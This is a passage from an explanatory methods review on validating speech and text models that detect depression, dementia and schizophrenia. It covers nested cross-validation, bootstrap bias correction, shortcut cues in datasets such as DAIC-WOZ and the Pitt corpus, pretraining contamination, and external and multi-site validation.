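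*Validating the Validation* (2019), a study of drug-discovery models, adapted Varoquaux's simulation from accuracy to AUC and also found that error bars from cross-validation were often too short, even with equal folds and well-behaved data.

### What repeated splits can and can't fix

Repeating cross-validation with new random divisions reduces the noise from how people happen to be split into folds, but not the noise from who happened to take part in the study. Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012) simulated both sources of noise in *Estimating misclassification error*. In their main results for ten-fold cross-validation with 50 or 100 people, the random division accounted for only 4 to 18% of the performance estimate's mean squared error. Averaging over unlimited repetitions would therefore have reduced the estimate's typical error by at most a tenth.

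Their classifier had one or five features and no settings to tune. Repetition helps more when a search can pick a different model after each split, as in Krstajic and colleagues' nested runs. It also helps a great deal when each split tests only a few people, because repeated splits eventually test everyone, which k-fold cross-validation does in its first run.

Repetition becomes misleading when researchers calculate the error bar from all the scores. In Varoquaux's simulation with 100 people, switching from leave-one-out to 50 random splits reduced the actual error only from ±10.3 to ±8.1 points, while the apparent error fell from ±7.4 to ±2.0. If a paper reports "75% ± 2%" over 50 splits of 100 people, the ±2% may measure only how much the splits differ. Using the number of people as n in the formula for a separate test set gives a more realistic minimum of ±8.5 points for a 95% margin.

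### A different "nested cross-validation" for confidence intervals

To get better intervals, Bates and colleagues invented a procedure that they also call nested cross-validation. It has two loops, but neither selects a model. The inner loop estimates accuracy, and the outer loop checks how far that estimate misses:

1. Divide the people into folds and set one fold aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimate of the error.
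3. Train one model on all the remaining folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between these two errors, then subtract the part that comes from having so few people in the fold set aside (the variance of their individual errors divided by their number).
5. Do this for every fold and for many random divisions, and average the results.

The square root of the average measures how far a cross-validated estimate typically is from the true error, and sets the width of the interval. In the simulation with 90 people and 1,000 features, ordinary intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. In a nearly identical setting, the new procedure reduced the miss rate from 28% to 13%, but its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide.

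Both methods are called nested cross-validation, which can mislead readers. The usual method nests the tuning, which removes selection bias from the score but doesn't provide a valid confidence interval. The method from Bates and colleagues gives a better interval, but if a team has already tuned the penalty on the same people, the score still has selection bias.

The procedure also requires a lot of computation. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions and about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. In *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, Cao and Stringer (2026) give a figure of 3,000 fits with five folds. A team that wants an interval for a tuned model would have to repeat its whole search for each of those fits. With 20 candidates and five inner folds, it would need about 303,000 fits in total.

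Cao and Stringer found a shortcut for ridge regression and related models that needs only one fit and some matrix algebra. Ridge regression is the default in the "text" package, but the shortcut measures squared error for one fixed penalty at a time, whereas the package tunes the penalty and reports a correlation.

Researchers have not settled on a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for a model's accuracy, so Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods on 19 problems in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. They point out that an interval can estimate either the accuracy of one particular model or the average accuracy of models produced by the same procedure. The two are often almost the same, but can differ substantially for flexible models such as random forests with many features. For ordinary linear regression, Bates and colleagues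 proved that, for a given set of features, a cross-validated score gives no information about whether a particular model is better or worse than the procedure's average.

### Correcting the score without an outer loop

Tsamardinos and colleagues remove selection bias without training any extra models. Their method reuses the predictions that ordinary cross-validation has already produced. With 100 people, 20 candidates and five folds, it works like this:

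1. Run five-fold cross-validation for every candidate and store the predictions. This gives a table with 100 rows, one per person, and 20 columns, one per candidate. Each prediction comes from a model that did not train on that person.
2. Draw 100 people at random from the table, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some people appear several times, and about 37 don't appear at all.
3. Find the candidate with the best score on the people drawn.
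4. Score that candidate on the people left out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 4.

The average is the corrected estimate. The final model is the one that flat cross-validation would have chosen, trained on everyone. The correction works because step 4 scores the chosen candidate on people who weren't used to pick it in step 3. The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic, probably because choosing with the roughly 63 different people in each draw is less reliable than choosing with all 100. If a person has several recordings, they all have to be drawn or left out together.

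In simulations with 20 to 1,000 people and 50 to 2,000 candidates, flat cross-validation overestimated accuracy by up to 17 points, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The corrected score was 1.3 points lower than the nested score on average and 3.4 points lower in the worst case, with 20 people. On subsets of nine real datasets, both methods had a small bias that varied by dataset. In one of them, a text classification problem, the nested AUC was 0.033 too high with 40 records.

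The correction needs about a tenth as many model fits as nested cross-validation. Tsamardinos and colleagues compared 610 candidates using ten folds. By their formulas, this takes 61,011 fits with nested cross-validation and 6,101 with the correction, including the final model in both cases. When they used the saved time to repeat the cross-validation ten times, they got a better final model than nested cross-validation gave on most datasets with 40 or more records.

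The order of resampling and cross-validation matters, because drawing people with replacement first can put copies of the same person in both training and test folds. When Ounpraseuth and colleagues tested this order with 50 people and five features, it gave an estimated error of 27% when the true error was 38%. An older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani compares the best candidate in each fold with the best candidate overall. It also trains no extra models, but Tsamardinos and colleagues found it erratic in small samples.

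The bootstrap correction covers only the choice among stored candidates. If the team selected features on all the data before the first step, the results in every column of the table are already too optimistic, and the correction doesn't fix that. Paraschakis and colleagues add that the method is only known to be valid when the list of candidates was fixed in advance. Many tuning programs don't meet this condition because they use early results to decide what to try next, as do researchers who adjust a model by hand. Nested cross-validation can handle a tuning program because it reruns the whole search in each outer fold, but neither method can rerun a researcher's manual adjustments.

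The range that contains the middle 95% of the 1,000 scores from step 4 also serves as a confidence interval. Paraschakis and colleagues tested a one-sided version on 11 real datasets with 766 candidates. This version gives a lower limit that the true AUC should exceed 95% of the time.

| Training records | True AUC above the limit, with the correction | True AUC above the limit, ignoring selection | Average distance from the corrected limit to the true AUC |
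|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93–97% of the time | 28–44% | 0.01–0.24 |
| 500 | 92–100% of the time | 59–90% | 0.02–0.06 |

The corrected limits were about as reliable as they should be, whereas an ordinary bootstrap of the winner's score gave limits that were far too high. With 50 records, though, a reliable limit could be too low to be useful. A model with a true AUC of 0.74 might get a lower limit of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Three of the four authors work for the company whose software produced the models, but they published their code and results.

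### When each model takes hours to train

Fine-tuning a speech or language model can take too long to repeat hundreds of times. The table shows the time needed to produce a score and a final model if each fit takes half an hour and any loop that uses folds has five.

| Approach | Fits | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation, 20 candidates | 606 | 303 |
| Bootstrap correction, 20 candidates | 101 | 50.5 |
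| Nested cross-validation, three candidates, one inner split instead of inner folds | 24 | 12 |
| One locked test set, 20 candidates compared on one validation set | 21 | 10.5 |
| Settings fixed in advance, ordinary cross-validation | 6 | 3 |

Freezing the encoder is often the alternative that needs the least computation. The team computes the embeddings once, and each fit of a small model on them then takes seconds, so even full nesting is practical. Gu and colleagues and Wiebel and colleagues both used frozen encoders. Freezing may reduce accuracy somewhat. In Yeh and colleagues' experiment without speaker overlap or adversarial training, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1 to 6 points, but with only 38 test participants these gains could be due to chance. Unless fine-tuning clearly helps, a frozen encoder with a trustworthy score is a better choice for a small study.

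Nested cross-validation is unnecessary if the settings are fixed in advance, using published defaults or data from people outside the study. Even a quick search on the study's own participants would bring the bias back. Sha and colleagues did no hyperparameter search in their clinic study and instead used their computing time to repeat runs with different random seeds. Doing the same with a fine-tuned network would multiply every number in the table by the number of seeds.

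A shorter list of candidates saves time and reduces the bias that needs correcting. If the team wants a longer list, it can add some candidates with almost no extra computation. A network that trains for ten rounds can produce predictions after each one, so 20 settings yield 200 candidates from the same 101 fits. The bootstrap correction then covers the choice of when to stop. Each candidate has to use the same stopping round in every fold, because letting each fold stop at its own best test score would inflate the score computed from the stored predictions.

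Tsamardinos and colleagues also save time by dropping candidates that are almost certainly worse than the current best before all the folds are finished. With 500 records, this usually made the search two to five times faster and hardly affected the final model. With 100 or fewer records, it sometimes discarded good candidates based on only a few predictions, and performance fell by up to 9%. They recommend waiting until each candidate has at least 50 predictions before dropping any.

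A locked test set works best with large datasets. With a small dataset, it takes little computation and gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and the team can use it only once.

### Matching the scheme to the study

The cut-offs in this table are rules of thumb based on the margins above. The sample size is the number of people, not recordings, and every split keeps each person's data together. If nesting would take too much computation, the next best choice is the bootstrap correction or a shorter list of candidates. A team that only wants to pick a model, and won't report its score, can use flat cross-validation if the candidates have similar numbers of settings.

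| People | Nothing selected | A program selects | Researchers also select by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | Repeated k-fold, with a margin of at least ±6 points | Repeated nested k-fold, or the bootstrap correction if the list is fixed in advance | Treat the score as exploratory until the model has been tried on new people |
| 200 to 1,000 | Repeated k-fold | Nested k-fold, or the bootstrap correction if the list is fixed in advance | Cross-validation for development, then one test on at least 100 people set aside at the start |
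| 1,000 to 10,000 | k-fold | Nested k-fold, or a locked test set of at least 500 people | A locked test set of at least 500 people |
| Over 10,000 | A locked test set of at least 2,000 people | The same | The same, with a new test set for each later round of development |

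## Which errors can no division of a single dataset reveal?

Every scheme described so far, even a locked test set of 2,000 people, tests a model on people from the dataset used to build it. The score therefore applies to future patients only if they resemble the people in that dataset and are interviewed and recorded in the same way. Suppose a team records its depressed participants in a hospital and its healthy ones in a university office. A model can score well by detecting the hum of the hospital's ventilation. The hum helps in every fold, so nested cross-validation gives a high score. That score is correct for more people recorded in the same two rooms, but the model will fail where the hum doesn't distinguish depressed people from healthy ones.

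Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut. They call its influence on a score the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Collecting data from more people in the same two rooms would only make the misleading score more precise.

### The interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ

In DAIC-WOZ, a hidden operator chose what Ellie, the animated interviewer, said from a list of 191 prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested whether these prompts alone reveal who is depressed. They trained Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network on the transcripts. The graph network links each interview to the words in it and estimates how strongly each word points to depression. One version of each model used only the participant's words, and another used only Ellie's. The table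 shows results for the 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. The F1 scores imply the numbers of correct classifications.

| Model | Words used | Macro F1 | Correct, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 26 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 30 |
| Graph network | Participant's | 0.85 | 30 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 31 |
| Graph network, "depressed" only if both versions agree | Both | 0.90 | 32 |

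Most of the graph network's evidence came from one stretch of Ellie's prompts, after the halfway point of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Ellie may ask anyone about a diagnosis of depression, but a "yes" leads to further questions, such as how long ago it was and whether the person still goes to therapy. Longformer still scored 0.84 when Burdisso and colleagues gave it only the second half of Ellie's prompts, but 0.60 when they gave it only the first half. The difference was much smaller for the participants' words, 0.73 against 0.67.

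These follow-up questions are informative because they show that the participant has reported a diagnosis. But they come from an operator who has already heard the answer and reacted to it. A tool that asks everyone the same questions would lose this cue, and an interviewer who has just heard about a diagnosis has little need for a model to detect it.

These scores are less certain than they look. The difference between the scores of the two graph network versions comes down to one person, and the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each model, apparently choosing the best by its score on these same 35 interviews. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and added the official test set and ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews with 64 depressed patients and 52 healthy people.

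| Interviews | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development (35) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test (47) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold (116) | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Both versions of the graph network lost 26 points between the development and test sets of DAIC-WOZ. Ellie used the same prompts in both sets, so losing a shortcut can't easily explain the drop. It more likely happened because Watawana and colleagues chose each model's settings by its development score, which came from only 35 people. Guessing at random would give a macro F1 of about 0.48 on the test set, so Ellie's prompts are probably a much weaker cue than the score of 0.88 suggests.

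The ANDROIDS result is harder to dismiss. Classification from the interviewer's words alone reached a macro F1 of 0.98, or about two mistakes in 116 people, even though interviewers were supposed to say as little as possible. The graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week. The interviewers may have talked differently to people they knew to be patients. Whatever the reason, the cue was present in all five folds, so cross-validation could not reveal that it came from the interviewer.

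### Silence in dementia recordings

Recording conditions can be an even stronger shortcut. The Pitt corpus, a standard dataset in dementia research, contains recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people describing a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, joined the silent stretches of each recording and fine-tuned a pretrained speech network on them. They used five-fold cross-validation with one recording per person, so no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. They repeated the analysis after removing background noise and evening out the volume, and compared the results with those from Mandarin recordings of the same task.

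| Audio used | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

The network classified people almost perfectly using only the silences in their recordings. Pauses can be a genuine sign of dementia, but joining the silences together hid how long each pause was, and cleaning the audio removed nearly all of the effect. On cleaned silence, the network was right about 63% of the time. Always answering "Alzheimer's" would have done as well, because the researchers had selected 168 people with Alzheimer's and 99 healthy people. Cleaning changed the Mandarin results by less than two points, which suggests it did little damage to the useful parts of the speech.

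A team that analysed only the whole original recordings would have reported an accuracy of 97%, with a margin of error of about two points for 255 people. That result would not have shown that background noise contributed perhaps 15 points.

The evidence for depression is much weaker. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) ran a similar test on five speech datasets, keeping speakers separate. They reported weighted F1 scores, which average the two classes in proportion to their size. On E-DAIC, the extended version of DAIC-WOZ, three sets of features scored 0.66 to 0.74 from silence and 0.66 to 0.75 from full recordings. Because only 66 of the 275 people were depressed, calling everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The classifier detected little from either silence or speech, so the similar scores are not good evidence of a shortcut.

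Jouaiti and Ma's clearest result concerns recordings of people who stutter. This dataset has no healthy group, so they predicted where each recording was made. The best F1 was 0.89 using silence and 0.85 using the full recording. With the same features, noise reduction lowered the silence score to 0.66 but left the full-recording score at 0.85. Cleaning the audio may therefore not hide where a recording was made, which matters whenever patients and healthy people are recorded in different places.

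Researchers can check existing data for such shortcuts by training a model on material that should not contain the answer, such as silence or the interviewer's questions. Jouaiti and Ma recommend doing this routinely. If the model scores well, there is a problem, but a low score rules out shortcuts only in the material tested.

### From one group of Reddit users to another

Text has no background noise, but the way researchers choose social media users can also create shortcuts. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze found in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (2020) that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved between platforms. They also found confounding factors that can inflate scores.

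Performance can fall even when the platform stays the same. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) uses three datasets from Reddit. In TRT, the "depressed" users had posted in a depression forum, and the comparison group came from a general question forum. In eRisk and RSDD, the "depressed" users had written that they had received a diagnosis. The paper compares a model trained on embeddings from BERT, a pretrained language model, with a more restricted model that scores each post for the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 and predicts depression only from those scores. The table shows results after training on TRT.

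| Test data | BERT, AUC | BERT, F1 | Symptom model, AUC | Symptom model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| eRisk | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| RSDD | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The BERT model's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.15 on eRisk, but it still ranked most depressed users above most others (AUC 0.84). About one eRisk user in eight is depressed, so flagging everyone would give an F1 of 0.22. A model that ranks users this well can score below 0.22 only if it misses most of the depressed ones, so the threshold no longer suited the data. A new threshold might recover much of the loss, but choosing it requires labelled data from the new population. On RSDD, the ranking itself was much worse.

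The symptom model did worse than BERT on TRT and better on the other two datasets. We would expect this if BERT had learned differences between the two groups of TRT users that have little to do with symptoms. Cross-validation within TRT would have favoured BERT, even though it transferred less well.

A related error arises when the label is an imperfect proxy for illness. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained a schizophrenia model on each of three groups of Twitter users: 861 followers of a schizophrenia charity, 412 people who wrote that they had schizophrenia, and 153 whose statements clinicians judged genuine. All three models did well on users chosen in the same way as their training group, but poorly on 88 clinically diagnosed patients and their comparison group. The model trained on the charity's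 followers did worst, presumably because carers and professionals follow such accounts too. The label may not be the only cause, because the patients had also posted far more than the followers (a median of about 28,600 posts against 320).

### From English to Mandarin speech

The cause of a failed transfer isn't always clear. Pattanayak and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on English interviews and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed. Logistic regression labelled all ten as healthy. Differences in how the two languages use pitch could explain this, but the same method also did little better than chance on these ten people when it was trained on other Mandarin speakers. Its AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.79 for training and testing in English. The two datasets also differ in age, recording conditions and interview structure, and ten people are too few to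 separate these explanations.

### When a language model has already read the test data

Large language models are trained on huge collections of public text, which may include the posts or transcripts that researchers later use as test data. Cross-validation can't prevent this overlap, because it occurs before anyone divides the dataset. Freezing the encoder doesn't help either, since pretraining has already shaped its weights.

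The harm depends on whether the model's pretraining data included the labels. If the data included only a person's posts, the model may represent them a little better than a new person's posts. If the labels appeared alongside the posts, the model can reproduce those labels from memory. This is a particular risk with Reddit, because its web pages show each post with the name of its forum, and some datasets derive their labels from forum membership. Researchers have to request access to DAIC-WOZ, which lowers the risk, but papers reproduce parts of it. For example, Burdisso and colleagues print an excerpt from one of the 35 development interviews.

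If a model recalls the labels of a share s of the test participants and classifies the others with accuracy a, its measured accuracy is:

a + (1 − a) × s

A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 76% if it had memorised one in five of the test labels. The share memorised is usually unknown, because developers seldom publish their full training data. Asking a model to continue a test transcript word for word can expose some memorised text, but a model that can't continue the transcript may still have been trained on it. A safer test uses posts or interviews produced after the model's training data ended, or recordings that have never been public.

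### Leaving out a whole site

A dataset from several clinics allows a stricter test than ordinary folds. In leave-one-site-out validation, a team sets aside everyone from one clinic, runs the whole model-building procedure on the other clinics, tests the resulting model on the clinic set aside, and repeats this for every clinic. The inner loop should preferably leave out whole clinics too, so that it favours models that work in new clinics.

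Suppose clinics A and B each contribute 100 people, and 80 are depressed at A but only 20 at B. A model that detects only which clinic a person attends will classify everyone at A as depressed and everyone at B as healthy. In nested cross-validation with no participant in both the training and test data, it will classify 160 of the 200 people correctly, or 80%. The same kind of model trained only on A will classify everyone at B as depressed, and its balanced accuracy there will be 50%.

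Leave-one-site-out cross-validation can't detect a shortcut that every site shares. If all the clinics record their patients on a ward and their healthy volunteers in an office, the difference in setting will help the model tell the two groups apart at each held-out clinic. External validation means testing a finished model, with its threshold fixed, on data collected separately. It can detect the shortcut if the new data don't contain it. E-DAIC would be a poor test of whether a DAIC-WOZ model relies on interviewer shortcuts, because both datasets use the same interview format.

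| Source of error | Nested cross-validation, participants kept apart | Leave-one-site-out, whole search repeated | External validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it if nobody used the external data to choose |
| Shortcut that differs between sites | Misses it | Can detect it | Can detect it |
| Shortcut shared by all sites in the dataset | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the new data lack the shortcut |
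| Threshold that does not suit a new population | Misses it | Can detect it | Can detect it |
| Test data used in pretraining | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the model has not read the new data |

### Why did schizophrenia models fail in other trials?

Psychiatric research that does not use speech offers a larger test of whether models transfer. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data from 1,513 people with schizophrenia in five drug trials. They trained elastic net, a penalised linear model, on 217 facts known at the start of treatment, such as symptom ratings and blood tests, to predict whether each person's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

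| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues conclude that such models depend heavily on context. The trials did recruit different groups, including teenagers in one, older adults in another, and people in their first episode of illness in another. But the study used flat cross-validation to choose among 400 combinations of penalties, so selection bias may explain some of the drop from 0.60 to 0.54.

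Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer another explanation: the models had too many useless predictors for the number of patients. They pooled data from 18 trials and drew training and test sets from it at random, so differences between trials could not cause a failure. With 33 predictors, elastic net reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, the average fell to 0.54, the same as Chekroud and colleagues had found in new trials.

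They also left out each of the 18 trials in turn and compared the result with those from random splits of the same size. The result was within the 95% range of the random splits for 16 trials, compared with about 17 expected if the trials were interchangeable. This comparison is useful for any study with several sites, because a low score at a new site may just mean that the model was weak everywhere.

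A combination of five models, trained on 4,384 people, scored 0.63 on held-out patients from the 18 trials and 0.68 on three trials not used for training or tuning, so external scores can be higher than internal ones. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports another successful transfer. Its models predicted remission in two groups of patients, one with established schizophrenia and one in a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy was 62 to 69% within each group and 64 to 66% when the models were tested on the other group.

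These results weaken the claim that treatment predictions can't transfer between trials, though the accuracies are modest. Hieronymus and colleagues used only trials of two closely related drugs, so ordinary clinics may differ from each other more than these trials did.

### One external dataset is also only one sample

One fair objection to external validation is that the second dataset has peculiarities of its own. Nguyen and colleagues' BERT model had an AUC of 0.84 on eRisk but 0.66 on RSDD. It would have seemed to rank new users reasonably well if they had tested it only on eRisk, and to barely work if they had used only RSDD.

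The number of places matters as well as the number of people. Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 70% across all clinics, with a standard deviation of 6 points between clinics. If a team tests c clinics with n people at each, the margin of error for the average accuracy is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √((0.06² + 0.7 × 0.3/n)/c)

| External test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 people at one clinic | ±15 points |
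| 1,000 people at one clinic | ±12 points |
| 100 people at each of ten clinics | ±5 points |

Testing ten times as many people at one clinic barely reduces the margin of error, because prediction at that clinic may be unusually easy or hard. Spreading the same 1,000 people over ten clinics reduces the margin by more than half. Even if a team knew the average accuracy across clinics exactly, accuracy at the next clinic could easily be anywhere from 58% to 82%.

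A single external test is still worth doing because it can reveal failures that no division of the original data could, though it can't show that a model will work everywhere. Ng and colleagues recommend continuing to validate clinical speech models after deployment, since microphones, patients and clinical practice can all change.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Two sets of guidelines apply to clinical prediction models, including those that use speech or text. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper should report. The checklist covers where and when researchers collected the data, how they used the data for development and evaluation, and how the development and evaluation data differ in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome. It also includes performance with confidence intervals and any differences in performance between places such as hospitals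 or countries.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge a study. It has separate questions about how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Readers assess both the risk of bias and the study's applicability, meaning how well it matches their intended use. A study that tested a model on interviews with Ellie might have a low risk of bias but poor applicability to a clinic that plans to analyse phone calls.

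Both guidelines make it easier to notice that patients and healthy people came from different places, but neither can reveal a shortcut the researchers did not know about. A paper on the original Pitt recordings could meet every item of TRIPOD+AI and still report 97% accuracy.
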